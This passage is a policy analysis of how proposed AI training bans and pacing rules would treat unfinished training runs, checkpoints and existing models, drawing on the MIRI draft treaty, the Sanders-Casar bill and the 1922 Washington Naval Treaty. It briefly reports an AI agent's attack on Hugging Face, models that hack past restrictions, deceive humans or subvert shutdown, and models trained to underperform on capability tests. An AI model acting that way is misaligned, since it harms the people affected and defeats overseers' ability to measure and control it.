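An appendix to the draft has a faster timetable. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Monitoring of the smallest clusters could take up to two years to begin, longer than Article V allows. The smallest clusters in each group would come under monitoring just before they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips, for example, would need 11.7 days to reach it and would be monitored by day 10. But a cluster of just under 10,000 chips could also run unmonitored for ten days, long enough for about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even 1,000 chips could exceed the 10²³ limit for old models in little more than a day.

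The notes on Article V also include a slower option, with ten days for sites above 100,000 chips and another thirty for those above 10,000. According to the notes, the drawback of staging is that it gives states more opportunity to hide chips. For a developer with an unfinished run, the choice of timetable matters more than the wording of the limits, because it determines whether anyone is monitoring when the limits take effect.

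It would be hard to prove afterwards what a developer had trained during the gap, because the draft requires a register of chips but not of models. A developer that revealed a much better model in the fifth month could claim to have finished training it before the treaty entered into force. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, cited as a precedent for the draft, listed the warships to scrap by name. A list of existing models and checkpoints, deposited on the first day, would make it harder to backdate a model.

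The draft contains two measures that would help. In a staged plan leading up to the agreement, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs in advance, so both would have a record of the unfinished ones. Article VII also requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot adequately verify. Governments could apply that rule to the largest clusters from the first day, but this would take some existing AI services offline until inspectors arrived.

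### Why existing models may keep running

Scher and colleagues would let old models run, partly because nobody could stop them all. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the parameters of many of them. Governments cannot recall published parameters, but they can prevent large modifications to the models, which need many chips.

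That argument does not apply to a model whose only copies are on the developer's own machines, still less to a checkpoint from an unfinished run. For these, the authors rely on their judgement that 2025's models were tolerable. MIRI said the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense", meaning they did not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe.

Allowing continued use also makes the agreement easier to accept and to check. A country that joins can keep its chips and AI services, under supervision, whereas the draft would deny chips to countries that stay out. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model), so inspectors could permit inference and block most training by restricting the cables. A ban on use would be far more intrusive, because a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics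 chips to train but only a few to run (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*).

Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, says explicitly that governments can leave inference alone only while no existing model is "catastrophically dangerous". His definition covers models that can cause catastrophic harm directly, models that can substantially help someone build such a system, and models that someone could modify into either. Modification matters for the transition rule because the draft allows 10²³ FLOP of further training. A model could be acceptable when the agreement takes effect and become dangerous through post-training that the agreement permits.

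Ordering a developer to delete a dangerous model would not solve the problem. Developers keep many copies of the parameters on different chips during training and save checkpoints throughout. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. According to Barnett, nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. Governments would have to monitor what people run, even on small clusters, and he thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster smaller than those inspectors watch.

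The same difficulty affects a halted run. If a government stops a run when it is 90 per cent complete, the developer still has a capable checkpoint, and the government cannot verify its deletion. It would have to guard the checkpoint or monitor its use throughout the ban. Stopping early is therefore much safer than stopping late, although Shavell's reasoning about sunk costs implies the opposite.

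### How far the condition holds in 2026

Barnett still treats existing systems as falling short of his definition, but he offers no test of particular models to support this. He expects the situation to change as companies race to automate AI research, and he warns that their increasingly capable models could soon be catastrophically dangerous. He adds that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development on its own. If so, nobody can certify that existing models meet the condition either.

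On MIRI's forecasts, the agreement could exempt the first models able to do the research it forbids, because the exemption covers every model that exists when the agreement enters into force. Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI did not "obviously seem capable enough" to advance superintelligence through inference, but they were writing about the models of August 2025. MIRI expected the agreement to enter into force one or two years after that, and also thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research autonomously in "just a couple of years".

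Better algorithms would also weaken the 10²³ FLOP limit. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the lowest rate applied to post-training, 10²³ FLOP would achieve after two years what 9 × 10²³ FLOP achieved at the start. At the highest rate, the limit would hardly constrain anyone. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this progress, but they would begin only when the agreement does.

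A limit on training would not have prevented the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026, because the harm came from running a trained model. The attack fell far short of a catastrophe.

Published models remain a practical exception because governments cannot recall them, whatever the risk. The case for automatically exempting unreleased models and checkpoints is weaker than it was in 2025. Negotiators could make continued use of either depend on an evaluation. The draft already lets the technical body test models, but only those that developers train or post-train under the agreement, so the body could not test an old model that its developer leaves unchanged.

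### What joint-project proposals do with rivals

Scher and colleagues would halt frontier training for everyone. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, perhaps decades later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which studies how such limits might end, Finke (2026) recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at its start would specify the conditions for safe development. He also warns that developers who are confident an agreement will expire on a fixed date can prepare to expand as soon as it does. A halted run would make that easier, since its developer could keep the checkpoint and resume training the day the agreement expires.

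Other proposals would set up the project immediately. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would make one international body the only organisation allowed to train models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would require cloud companies to prevent larger runs by anyone else. *Taking control* (2023) also combines an exclusive consortium with a global cap on compute, so that the consortium can study dangerous systems without a race.

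Hausenloy and colleagues call for an immediate restriction on outside development, but they leave the enforcement rules to others and never mention unfinished runs. The word "immediate" suggests that these runs would stop, but a cloud company told to prevent large runs could either cut off existing customers or only refuse new ones. They also expect the ban to begin as separate national moratoria, which could give each country its own cutoff date. A developer could then copy a checkpoint from a country where the ban had started to one where it had not, and finish the run there.

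The consortium proposal is nearly as brief about existing models. The consortium would begin by experimenting with the largest current ones, at the level of GPT-4, but the proposal leaves open whether companies would hand these over or the consortium would train its own. It would bar advanced models from spreading outside the consortium, but it does not specify whether a company could keep selling access to one it already had. This matters because the consortium is meant to have a monopoly, and its first task would be to match existing capabilities with provably safe designs. If companies kept their models in the meantime, the consortium would start out behind the rivals it was supposed to replace.

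A government could also end training runs outside its own project without a formal ban. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under direct government control and points out that it might monopolise the necessary computing resources, which would in practice ban other runs. With no statute to set a cutoff date, each of those runs would end when its developer lost the chips, and the developer would keep a checkpoint that it could not finish training.

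Belfield prefers to absorb rivals into the US-led allied partnership. If the partnership went well, private developers could join it fully, and those that stayed out could train smaller models or build on others' models. He stresses that this would not ban private frontier runs, although the partnership would get most advanced chips first and the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one.

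A merger of this kind could deal with unfinished runs by letting the partnership take over the checkpoint, staff and chips together, then decide whether the run was safe to complete. The developer would lose less than under a ban, and no outside rival would be left with the finished model. But the developer would have to agree to the terms, and it could demand better ones if its model was almost complete. Announcing the merger in advance could therefore set off the same rush as announcing a ban.

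## United States proposals and voluntary delays in 2026

The draft treaties would not stop anything until the United States and China agreed. In 2026, American legislators, forecasters and one leading developer proposed measures that do not require another country's agreement. These measures differ widely in how they treat work already under way.

### A pause with no grace period

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that advanced AI means systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, and that the pause would start immediately. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and issued its rules. Companies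 would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The bill is therefore a ban on unlicensed frontier AI, with no licences available until the pause ends.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before introducing the bill, makes no exception for unfinished runs. A developer two weeks from the end of a run would have to stop and would have no department to ask for permission.

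The threshold may leave a small gap for runs that are still below it when the pause begins. Suppose a developer has planned a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has used 8 × 10²⁴ by then. Under a literal reading, the system has not yet been trained on 10²⁵ operations, so the developer could use another 2 × 10²⁴, about 9 per cent of the remaining compute, before the pause applied. If prosecutors counted the planned total instead, the run would stop on the first day. The EU guidelines avoid this ambiguity because developers are asked to estimate total compute before pre-training starts.

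Partly trained models would pose another difficulty when the pause ended. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. A developer whose model was already 70 per cent trained could not meet the first requirement. The department could accept a late plan covering the remaining work, or make the developer start again from random parameters. Starting again would waste the compute already used, but it would remove any reward for having rushed.

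Because the pause ends with an event, developers could not plan around a known end date, which Finke feared they would do under a fixed-term agreement. But politicians could manipulate the event. The Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm a secretary, and a president who wanted faster AI development could fill the posts quickly and issue minimal rules.

The sponsors also supplied an argument against transition relief. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Temporarily Pause*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of new models if their safeguards fell behind. The sponsors present the bill as holding the companies to these promises. A company that made such a promise can hardly claim that it firmly expected to finish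 a run when it started. It could still argue that its safeguards had kept up, so the promise did not apply.

### Possession, removal and destruction

A ban that covers only training leaves the developer with a checkpoint it can use. The Sanders-Casar bill also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen wrote in Reason in November 2026 that the bill lists six of these, and that no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system showing even one. Deployment includes use inside the company. The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call reports that others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions.

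The word "possess" matters most for a transition, because a developer that halts a run still possesses its checkpoints. If one of them shows a listed trait, halting is not enough to comply. A company that keeps a finished but unreleased model with such a trait would also fail to comply, as, apparently, would anyone who has downloaded a published one. Scher and colleagues would let all of these models run.

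According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of superintelligence. An existing model with a listed trait might therefore survive in altered form. But removing a capability usually takes further training, so the law would have to permit some retraining of large models during the pause. The department would also have to deal with older checkpoints, which still have the capabilities the developer removed from the latest one.

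The timetable makes this harder, because if the ban on possession applied from the first day, as the pause does, holders would be in breach before a department existed to supervise removal. An interim duty to store the parameters securely and not run them would solve this for companies, but not for the many people who hold copies of published models.

Destruction raises the problem Barnett described, since nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. A national government is better placed than a foreign inspector, because its police can search premises and question staff. Sanders and Casar also propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. These penalties would discourage an employee from keeping a hidden copy but would not show whether one existed.

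Their summary also counts a system as superintelligent if someone could "easily" modify it to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This could include a checkpoint from late in a run, because the developer already has the chips, data and code to finish training. A model that is 95 per cent trained would then have to be destroyed, while one that is 10 per cent trained might only have to be paused, which is the opposite of what Shavell's reasoning about sunk costs implies.

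### Whether the bill would outlaw AI already in use

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw the models that frontier companies are developing now. The sponsors wrote in their September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", and both abilities are on the bill's list. He accepts that people could argue about the word "greatly". METR, a non-profit evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Even if that is not great acceleration, a model that automates research already meets the definition.

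The sponsors' closest response to Schlangen's objection came two months before he wrote. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The pause does not apply to smaller models, but Casar's remarks do not answer the objection because, in Schlangen's account, the ban on precursor traits has no compute threshold and extends to possession.

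The sponsors might accept a ban on existing systems with precursor traits. Casar said in the announcement that companies had built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and someone who believes that has little reason to exempt them. The bill would then need a timetable for withdrawing services that people use every day. If the sponsors did not intend that result, they could ban only the development of such systems and let people keep existing ones, but this would restore the incentive to finish training before enactment.

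Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. Developers cannot be sure which abilities a model will have until they have trained it. Anyone who continued a large run after enactment, knowing that more training might produce a listed trait, could therefore be reckless even if they did not expect the trait to appear.

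The pause would start as soon as the bill became law, but developers already have notice of it. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, and bills lapse when a Congress ends, so they would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Casar has since described a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI as a priority for the new Congress. A run that starts now could finish long before either bill became law. A cutoff at the date of introduction would remove the advantage of starting early, but it would penalise people for training that was legal at the time.

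### Half-built data centres

Sanders had earlier introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 25 March. It would halt "the construction of new data centers" until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI. The bill's findings, as given in *AI Data Center Moratorium* from Sanders's Senate office, quote an open letter that called for laboratories to "immediately pause" training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

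"New" could describe a site where nobody has broken ground, or any site that is not yet finished. Which meaning applies depends on the verbs in the law. If the law says only that construction may not commence, a builder who has laid the foundations can carry on. If it says construction may neither commence nor proceed, the builder must stop, however much the owner has spent. By contrast, American energy rules that depend on when construction started protect half-built plants.

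The stricter wording suits buildings better than training runs. A half-built data centre cannot train anything, and officials can see whether construction has stopped, whereas a stopped run leaves a working model that staff can copy in a few hours. A construction moratorium would also allow runs in existing data centres to finish. It would mainly affect later runs that depended on the unfinished sites, and some developers could move those runs to chips they already had.

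### An order that reached released models

Lawfare recounted in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used its existing export control authority on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. An executive order issued in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare described the outcome as licensing in practice.

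The EU's transition rules and the MIRI draft both favour models that already exist. The June order gave no such protection to the two models it covered, although customers were already using them. If companies expect more such orders, they have less to gain from rushing out a model before a cutoff, because releasing it no longer guarantees that it can stay on the market.

The models returned to service after nineteen days, so Anthropic had not needed to destroy them to withdraw them. At the start of a ban, a licensing authority could similarly suspend the most capable commercial models while it tested them, then restore those that passed. This works only if the developer serves the model from machines it controls or rents and has not published the parameters. Suspension also puts part of the burden on customers, who may have built products on the model and have no say in how long the tests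 take.

To stop a developer from training its next model, a government has to control how the developer uses chips, because taking an existing model off the market does not in itself prevent further training.

### Giving all the chips to customers

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI development. Soon afterwards, in August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four ways to do this. The group spent about a week on its proposals and calls them tentative. It believes the government could impose some form of pacing with little preparation.

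The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use their chips only for inference for outside customers and to leave any spare chips idle.

This rule stops a run with one day left as well as one that started yesterday. An auditor therefore needs to know only what the chips are doing, not when a run began or whether post-training belongs to it. The company continues to earn money from its finished models, which offsets some of its loss without a government payment.

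The AI Futures Project identifies several ways around the rule. An outside firm could pose as a customer, use the model to generate training data and send it back to the developer. A developer could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, and that auditors with broad internal access check that they comply. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice if penalties were harsh enough.

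It also warns that companies could generate training data before a pause. Much of the material for training a new model now comes from older models, which write solutions to problems or attempt tasks for graders to score. Suppose a new model needs 40 days of data generation and then 60 days of training on the same chips. A developer that generates the data before the pause can finish the model 60 days after the pause ends, while one that waits will need 100 days. The stored data is neither a checkpoint nor an unfinished run, so most cutoff rules would not cover it. A government could forbid training on AI-generated data made after the announcement, but a company can easily change the date on a file.

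During the pause, engineers would also keep finding cheaper ways to run models. That helps customers and lowers the cost of later reinforcement learning, which requires running the model many times on each task.

The group regards the full pause as a stopgap. Its next option would reserve perhaps 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities. The company would have to publish the safety research. The auditor would then not need to decide which experiments are really about safety, since a company gains little from capability research that it must share with competitors. An unfinished run could continue on the 5 per cent. A run that had been using half of the company's chips and had 30 days left would then need 300 days, even if the company did no other capability research. The government would measure capabilities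 and adjust the shares as it learned how well they worked.

In the long run, the group would prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1 per cent monthly chance of an existential catastrophe, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk. An assessor could then let a nearly finished run continue if there was strong evidence that the model was safe. The group admits that this depends on subjective judgement, that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could abuse the process. Kaplow's warning about lobbying for case-by-case relief also applies.

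### Research with older models only

The remaining option from the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model in their AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. The public would often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it.

This gives every model its own cutoff date. If the rule took effect on 1 January 2027, a model that finished training on 1 November 2026 could go on sale immediately, but researchers could not use it to build its successor until 1 August 2027. Researchers already using it that way would have to go back to a model finished by 1 April 2026. The waiting period applies to existing models too, and developers may continue training runs already under way.

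The rule also removes most of the reason to rush to meet a deadline. Under a fixed cutoff, a developer that finishes one day late may lose the whole model, whereas under the nine-month rule it loses one day of research use.

The difficulty is deciding when a model has finished training. If every update restarted the nine-month period, researchers would stop updating the models they relied on, even to fix faults. If updates never restarted the period, a company could take a nine-month-old model and train it much further, as the EU guidelines permit. The group also considers a limit based on measured capability, which would close this loophole. A company might train a model to underperform on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

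The nine-month rule would not preserve a joint project's monopoly, because outside developers could still finish and sell frontier models. But a government might combine the rule with an exemption for unfinished runs, so that developers could not immediately use a model completed under the exemption to help design another.

### Anthropic's postponed run

Anthropic adopted a much shorter, voluntary version of this wait on 30 November 2026. That September, its chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slower capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, he announced in a second essay that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

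A developer loses least by stopping a run before it starts. When Anthropic delayed its run, it had no checkpoint to protect, had spent little or none of the compute for the main run, and could use the chips for something else. It therefore lost far less than it would have by interrupting the same run halfway.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, compared with Anthropic's six weeks. He thinks it would probably also take international coordination, because the American lead over China is far shorter than that.

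A six-week postponement may delay the next model by less than six weeks, because research continues in the meantime and can reduce the compute the run needs. The effect can be estimated roughly from Barnett's range for better algorithms, a 3- to 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a run would take 100 days if it began now, and the developer applies every improvement made before the start. At the lowest rate, a run that begins six weeks later needs about 12 per cent less compute and takes 88 days, so the model arrives 30 days late. At the highest rate, the run takes about 62 days and the model arrives only four days late. A transition rule that stops large runs but permits unlimited small experiments would lose part of its effect in the same way.

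Anthropic also committed not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training it, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Häggström considers this waiting period hopelessly short. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's other proposals for legislation, which include evaluators who work inside companies with access like that of employees. These evaluators could check which model researchers were using.

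In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to every new model. They are still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both are shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing would gain.

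Lifland welcomes Anthropic's steps but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want development to resume as slowly as the American lead allowed.

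Voluntary delay could also put a company at a disadvantage under a later ban. Suppose Congress protected all runs begun before 15 December 2026. A rival that started in November could finish its model, while Anthropic, having waited until January, could not start. Companies that expected such a rule would avoid postponing runs. Congress could avoid this by protecting no unfinished runs, or by letting developers register postponed runs under their original start dates. Registration would need evidence from before the postponement, such as chip reservations and a fixed training plan, because otherwise any company could claim it had been about to begin.

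## The Washington Naval Treaty and half-built battleships

Governments would need less evidence about start dates if they named the exempt training runs one by one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this with warships. It limited the capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The first three had large building programmes at the time. The United States had already spent $332 million on fifteen unfinished ships, according to the New Zealand delegate's official report (Salmond 1922, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*).

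Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap all fifteen, though some were more than 80 per cent built. In his speech (printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Harding and Hughes 1921), he conceded that the loss would be heavy but argued that every ship a navy completed would lead its rivals to build another. In Shavell's terms, the harm from finishing a ship includes the ships that others build in reply, so money already spent is a weaker reason to continue than it seems. The same applies to a training run if completing it would push competitors to start larger ones.

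For smaller warships, Hughes proposed a test based on when construction started. A navy could complete any ship whose keel it had laid by 11 November, the day before he spoke, so no navy could start more ships to beat the deadline. He also proposed banning the making of parts for replacement ships before governments authorised them. The AI Futures Project has a similar concern about companies stockpiling training data before a pause. The treaty included neither rule and did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

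### A closed list of ships

*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) lists by name and tonnage the capital ships each power could keep. Under Article II, the United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all others, "built or building", apart from a few stated exceptions. The drafters therefore did not need to define when construction began or ended. The scrapping tables list thirteen American and six Japanese ships with an age of zero.

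The treaty also capped the total tonnage of replacement ships at 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. With some exceptions, nobody could begin one until November 1931.

Navies could alter the listed ships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each, about 9 per cent of the tonnage of the largest Japanese ships. A separate clause let Britain finish a refit of the battle cruiser *Renown* that it had suspended. By contrast, the EU guidelines set no limit on how far a provider may develop its own old model.

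A list of exempt AI models could copy the treaty's restriction on alterations, for instance by allowing further training only to correct security flaws. A ship's name identifies one hull, but a developer can change a model's parameters and keep its name, so the list would need to include a cryptographic hash of each model file, a short string that changes if any parameter does. Each permitted update would then need a new entry.

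A hash would not reveal a checkpoint that the developer had left off the list. Battleships were much harder to hide than checkpoints. In February 1921 the British government gave Parliament estimated completion dates for five large ships under construction in Japan (Hansard, 1921). No outsider could make similar estimates for training runs without access to the developers' records or chips.

The closed list also took effect slowly. The duty to scrap ships began when the treaty entered into force on 17 August 1923, eighteen months after the powers signed it. The United States stopped work on the battleship *Washington* two days after signing, but a less cooperative government could have kept building. Eighteen months is long enough to complete several frontier training runs, so a treaty with a list of exempt models would need to halt work on unlisted models from the day of signature.

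### How finished the *Mutsu* was

Hughes's proposal named the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* among the ships to scrap and described it as "launched". A launched ship is afloat but may still lack its guns and much of its equipment. But according to Warships Research's *Japanese navy strengthened by new warships* (2012), Japan had launched *Mutsu* in May 1920 and had already commissioned it, or taken it into naval service, on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before Hughes spoke.

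Accounts differ on whether the ship was complete. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, treats it as finished, while Old Tokyo, a site on Japanese history, describes it as "nearing completion". In a common version, Japan hurried the ship into service unfinished to save it from the conference.

The dates fit a rush to finish *Mutsu* but do not prove one. In late September, Dominion's *The Japanese Navy* (1921), a newspaper report from Tokyo, still listed the ship among the vessels nearing completion. An engine-trial summary dated 14 October, *軍艦陸奥(全力予行及後進)運転成績摘要* (1921), covers a preliminary run at full power, and the navy commissioned the ship ten days later. Japan had known since the summer that a conference on naval limits was coming, but Hughes had kept his plan secret, so the Japanese navy could only guess that he would treat unfinished ships differently. The British government had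 expected *Mutsu* by mid-1921, so the ship was late by that forecast. To settle the matter, historians would need yard records showing what work remained on 24 October.

Japan's case after 12 November rested on the status of *Mutsu*. Japanese newspapers argued that the ship was in commission and so should be treated like the one new American battleship that Hughes would spare, according to a press report of 19 November in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*. On 1 December the Japanese navy assigned *Mutsu* to a battleship division.

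The two governments also disagreed about how to count unfinished ships. Hughes wanted American, British and Japanese capital ship tonnage set at a ratio of 10:10:6, with a half-built ship counted at half its tonnage. In a telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he called 10:6 generous because the true ratio on this basis was nearer 10:5. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records Hughes telling the French ambassador that by early December the naval experts largely agreed on the figures but not on whether unfinished ships should count at all.

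The American position gave a country credit for work done without letting it finish the ship. A licensing authority could similarly stop a training run but pay the developer for the part already completed. But this would give developers a reason to speed up before the cutoff or exaggerate their progress.

Estimates of progress were unreliable even for battleships. The United States launched *West Virginia* on 19 November, a week after offering to scrap it. A press report put spending at $15 million, with another $10 million to come, which makes the ship 60 per cent complete by cost. Naval Gazing says the ship was over 90 per cent complete, but it did not enter service until December 1923. In mid-December an official statement described its sister ship *Washington* as about 90 per cent complete, but that ship was only about 76 per cent complete when work stopped in February.

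A completion test would reward haste more in AI than it did in shipbuilding. A shipyard needs months to finish a hull, and other countries can watch the work, while a developer can end a run early and declare the latest checkpoint finished the same afternoon. If the test instead used the percentage of the run completed, the developer could measure that by compute, money or days elapsed, whichever gave the highest figure.

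### What the exception cost

Hughes, the Japanese navy minister Kato Tomosaburo and the British delegate Arthur Balfour reached the deal on 13 December after a long meeting. According to a report the next day, also titled *The Naval Ratio* (Papers Past), Kato accepted the ratio but pleaded to keep *Mutsu* because feeling in Japan was so strong. Schoolchildren had helped pay for the ship, as the historian George Herring notes in an extract on Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020), so public feeling may have mattered as much as the state of the ship. Balfour agreed on condition that the ratio did not change.

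Hughes's original plan would have left each of the three navies with one "post-Jutland" ship, built using lessons from the 1916 Battle of Jutland. With *Mutsu*, Japan would have two. The official statement of 15 December, reported in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, sets out what the other two navies received to restore the balance.

| Power | What the deal allowed | What it had to scrap in return | Post-Jutland ships, original plan and final treaty |
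|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Keep *Mutsu* | *Settsu*, an older battleship | 1 and 2 |
| United States | Complete two ships, in the end *Colorado* and *West Virginia* | *North Dakota* and *Delaware* | 1 and 3 |
| Britain | Build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons | *Thunderer*, *King George V*, *Ajax* and *Centurion* | 1 and 3 |

One exception raised the number of modern battleships from three to eight. Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons in May 1922 that Britain had "no alternative" to building if the agreed ratios were to hold (Hansard (1922)). Salmond was pleased because Britain gained ships it would otherwise have had no right to build and its shipyards gained work. In October 1922 American naval experts complained that the new ships would give Britain an "edge" for years, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*.

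Kato also won a freeze on new fortifications in parts of the Pacific, but this was not part of the deal over *Mutsu*. The First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes it as compensation for Japan's lower ratio.

A government that let one developer finish a run because it was 95 per cent complete could expect similar demands from developers at 80 or 60 per cent. If it gave in to three of them, the joint project would begin with three rivals. The naval powers limited the harm from such exceptions by making each country scrap older ships in exchange. The American and Japanese fleets therefore kept the number of capital ships that Hughes had first proposed, and Britain's fell from 22 to 20. Requiring developers to retire old AI models would work poorly, because a developer loses little by retiring one after finishing a better one, and it may secretly keep a copy. Requiring them to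 surrender chips would work better, because chips are scarce and physical, and a developer that gave some up to finish its current run would have fewer for later training.

Refusing every exception to a treaty risks losing signatories. Japan might not have signed if it had had to give up *Mutsu*, and then all the building programmes could have continued. A national legislature can refuse exceptions more easily because it doesn't need each developer's consent.

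### Scrapping and conversion

The treaty defined scrapping in physical terms. Within six months of its entry into force, a navy had to remove or destroy a condemned ship's guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and other fighting equipment, along with either its side armour or its main engines. It then had another year to sink the ship, break it up or convert it into a target. Time magazine reported that the US Navy had disposed of a long list of finished and unfinished ships within those eighteen months.

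The treaty did not provide for inspectors. According to the foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), Harold and Margaret Sprout concluded in the first serious history of the conference that governments should police such agreements and rely less on goodwill. Still, rivals could see whether a battleship had lost its turrets. A developer told to disable a checkpoint could encrypt it and hand over the key, but Barnett's problem would remain because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

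Article IX allowed each power to save money by converting two ships due for scrapping, finished or unfinished, into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, although the normal limit for a carrier was 27,000. Four unfinished hulls from the American and Japanese scrapping tables became carriers.

| Carrier | Begun as | Official tonnage as a carrier | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* | American battle cruiser | 33,000 | Sunk in the Battle of the Coral Sea, 1942 |
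| *Saratoga* | American battle cruiser | 33,000 | Survived the war; sunk in a 1946 atomic test |
| *Akagi* | Japanese battle cruiser | 26,900 | Attacked Pearl Harbor; sunk at Midway, 1942 |
| *Kaga* | Japanese battleship | 26,900 | Attacked Pearl Harbor; sunk at Midway, 1942 |

Japan had first chosen *Amagi*, but the 1923 earthquake wrecked its hull. The treaty left the choice of ships open, so the navy could substitute *Kaga*. The Americans added the 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for protecting existing ships to the 33,000-ton allowance, and built carriers of about 36,000 tons. Developers could combine exemptions in the same way if one rule let them finish a small run and another let them post-train the result.

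The converted ships counted towards each country's limit on carrier tonnage. The two American ships used almost half of the United States' 135,000 tons, and the two Japanese ships used about two-thirds of Japan's 81,000. But these limits were generous, 69 per cent higher than the 80,000 and 48,000 tons Hughes had first proposed.

The carriers turned out to be more dangerous than the negotiators expected. In December 1941 aircraft from *Akagi*, *Kaga* and four other carriers sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Seven of these were on the treaty's list of ships to keep, and the eighth, *West Virginia*, had escaped scrapping through the *Mutsu* deal. In an argument that appears in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the political scientist Hedley Bull held that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines. All three navies were already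 working on a carrier before the treaty, but it gave two of those navies large hulls to build on.

Parts of other condemned ships also survived. When Japan rebuilt *Mutsu* in the 1930s, it fitted modified turrets stored from the unfinished *Tosa* class, which gave the guns a longer range. A developer could similarly stop a forbidden run and use its data, code and test results to improve a permitted model.

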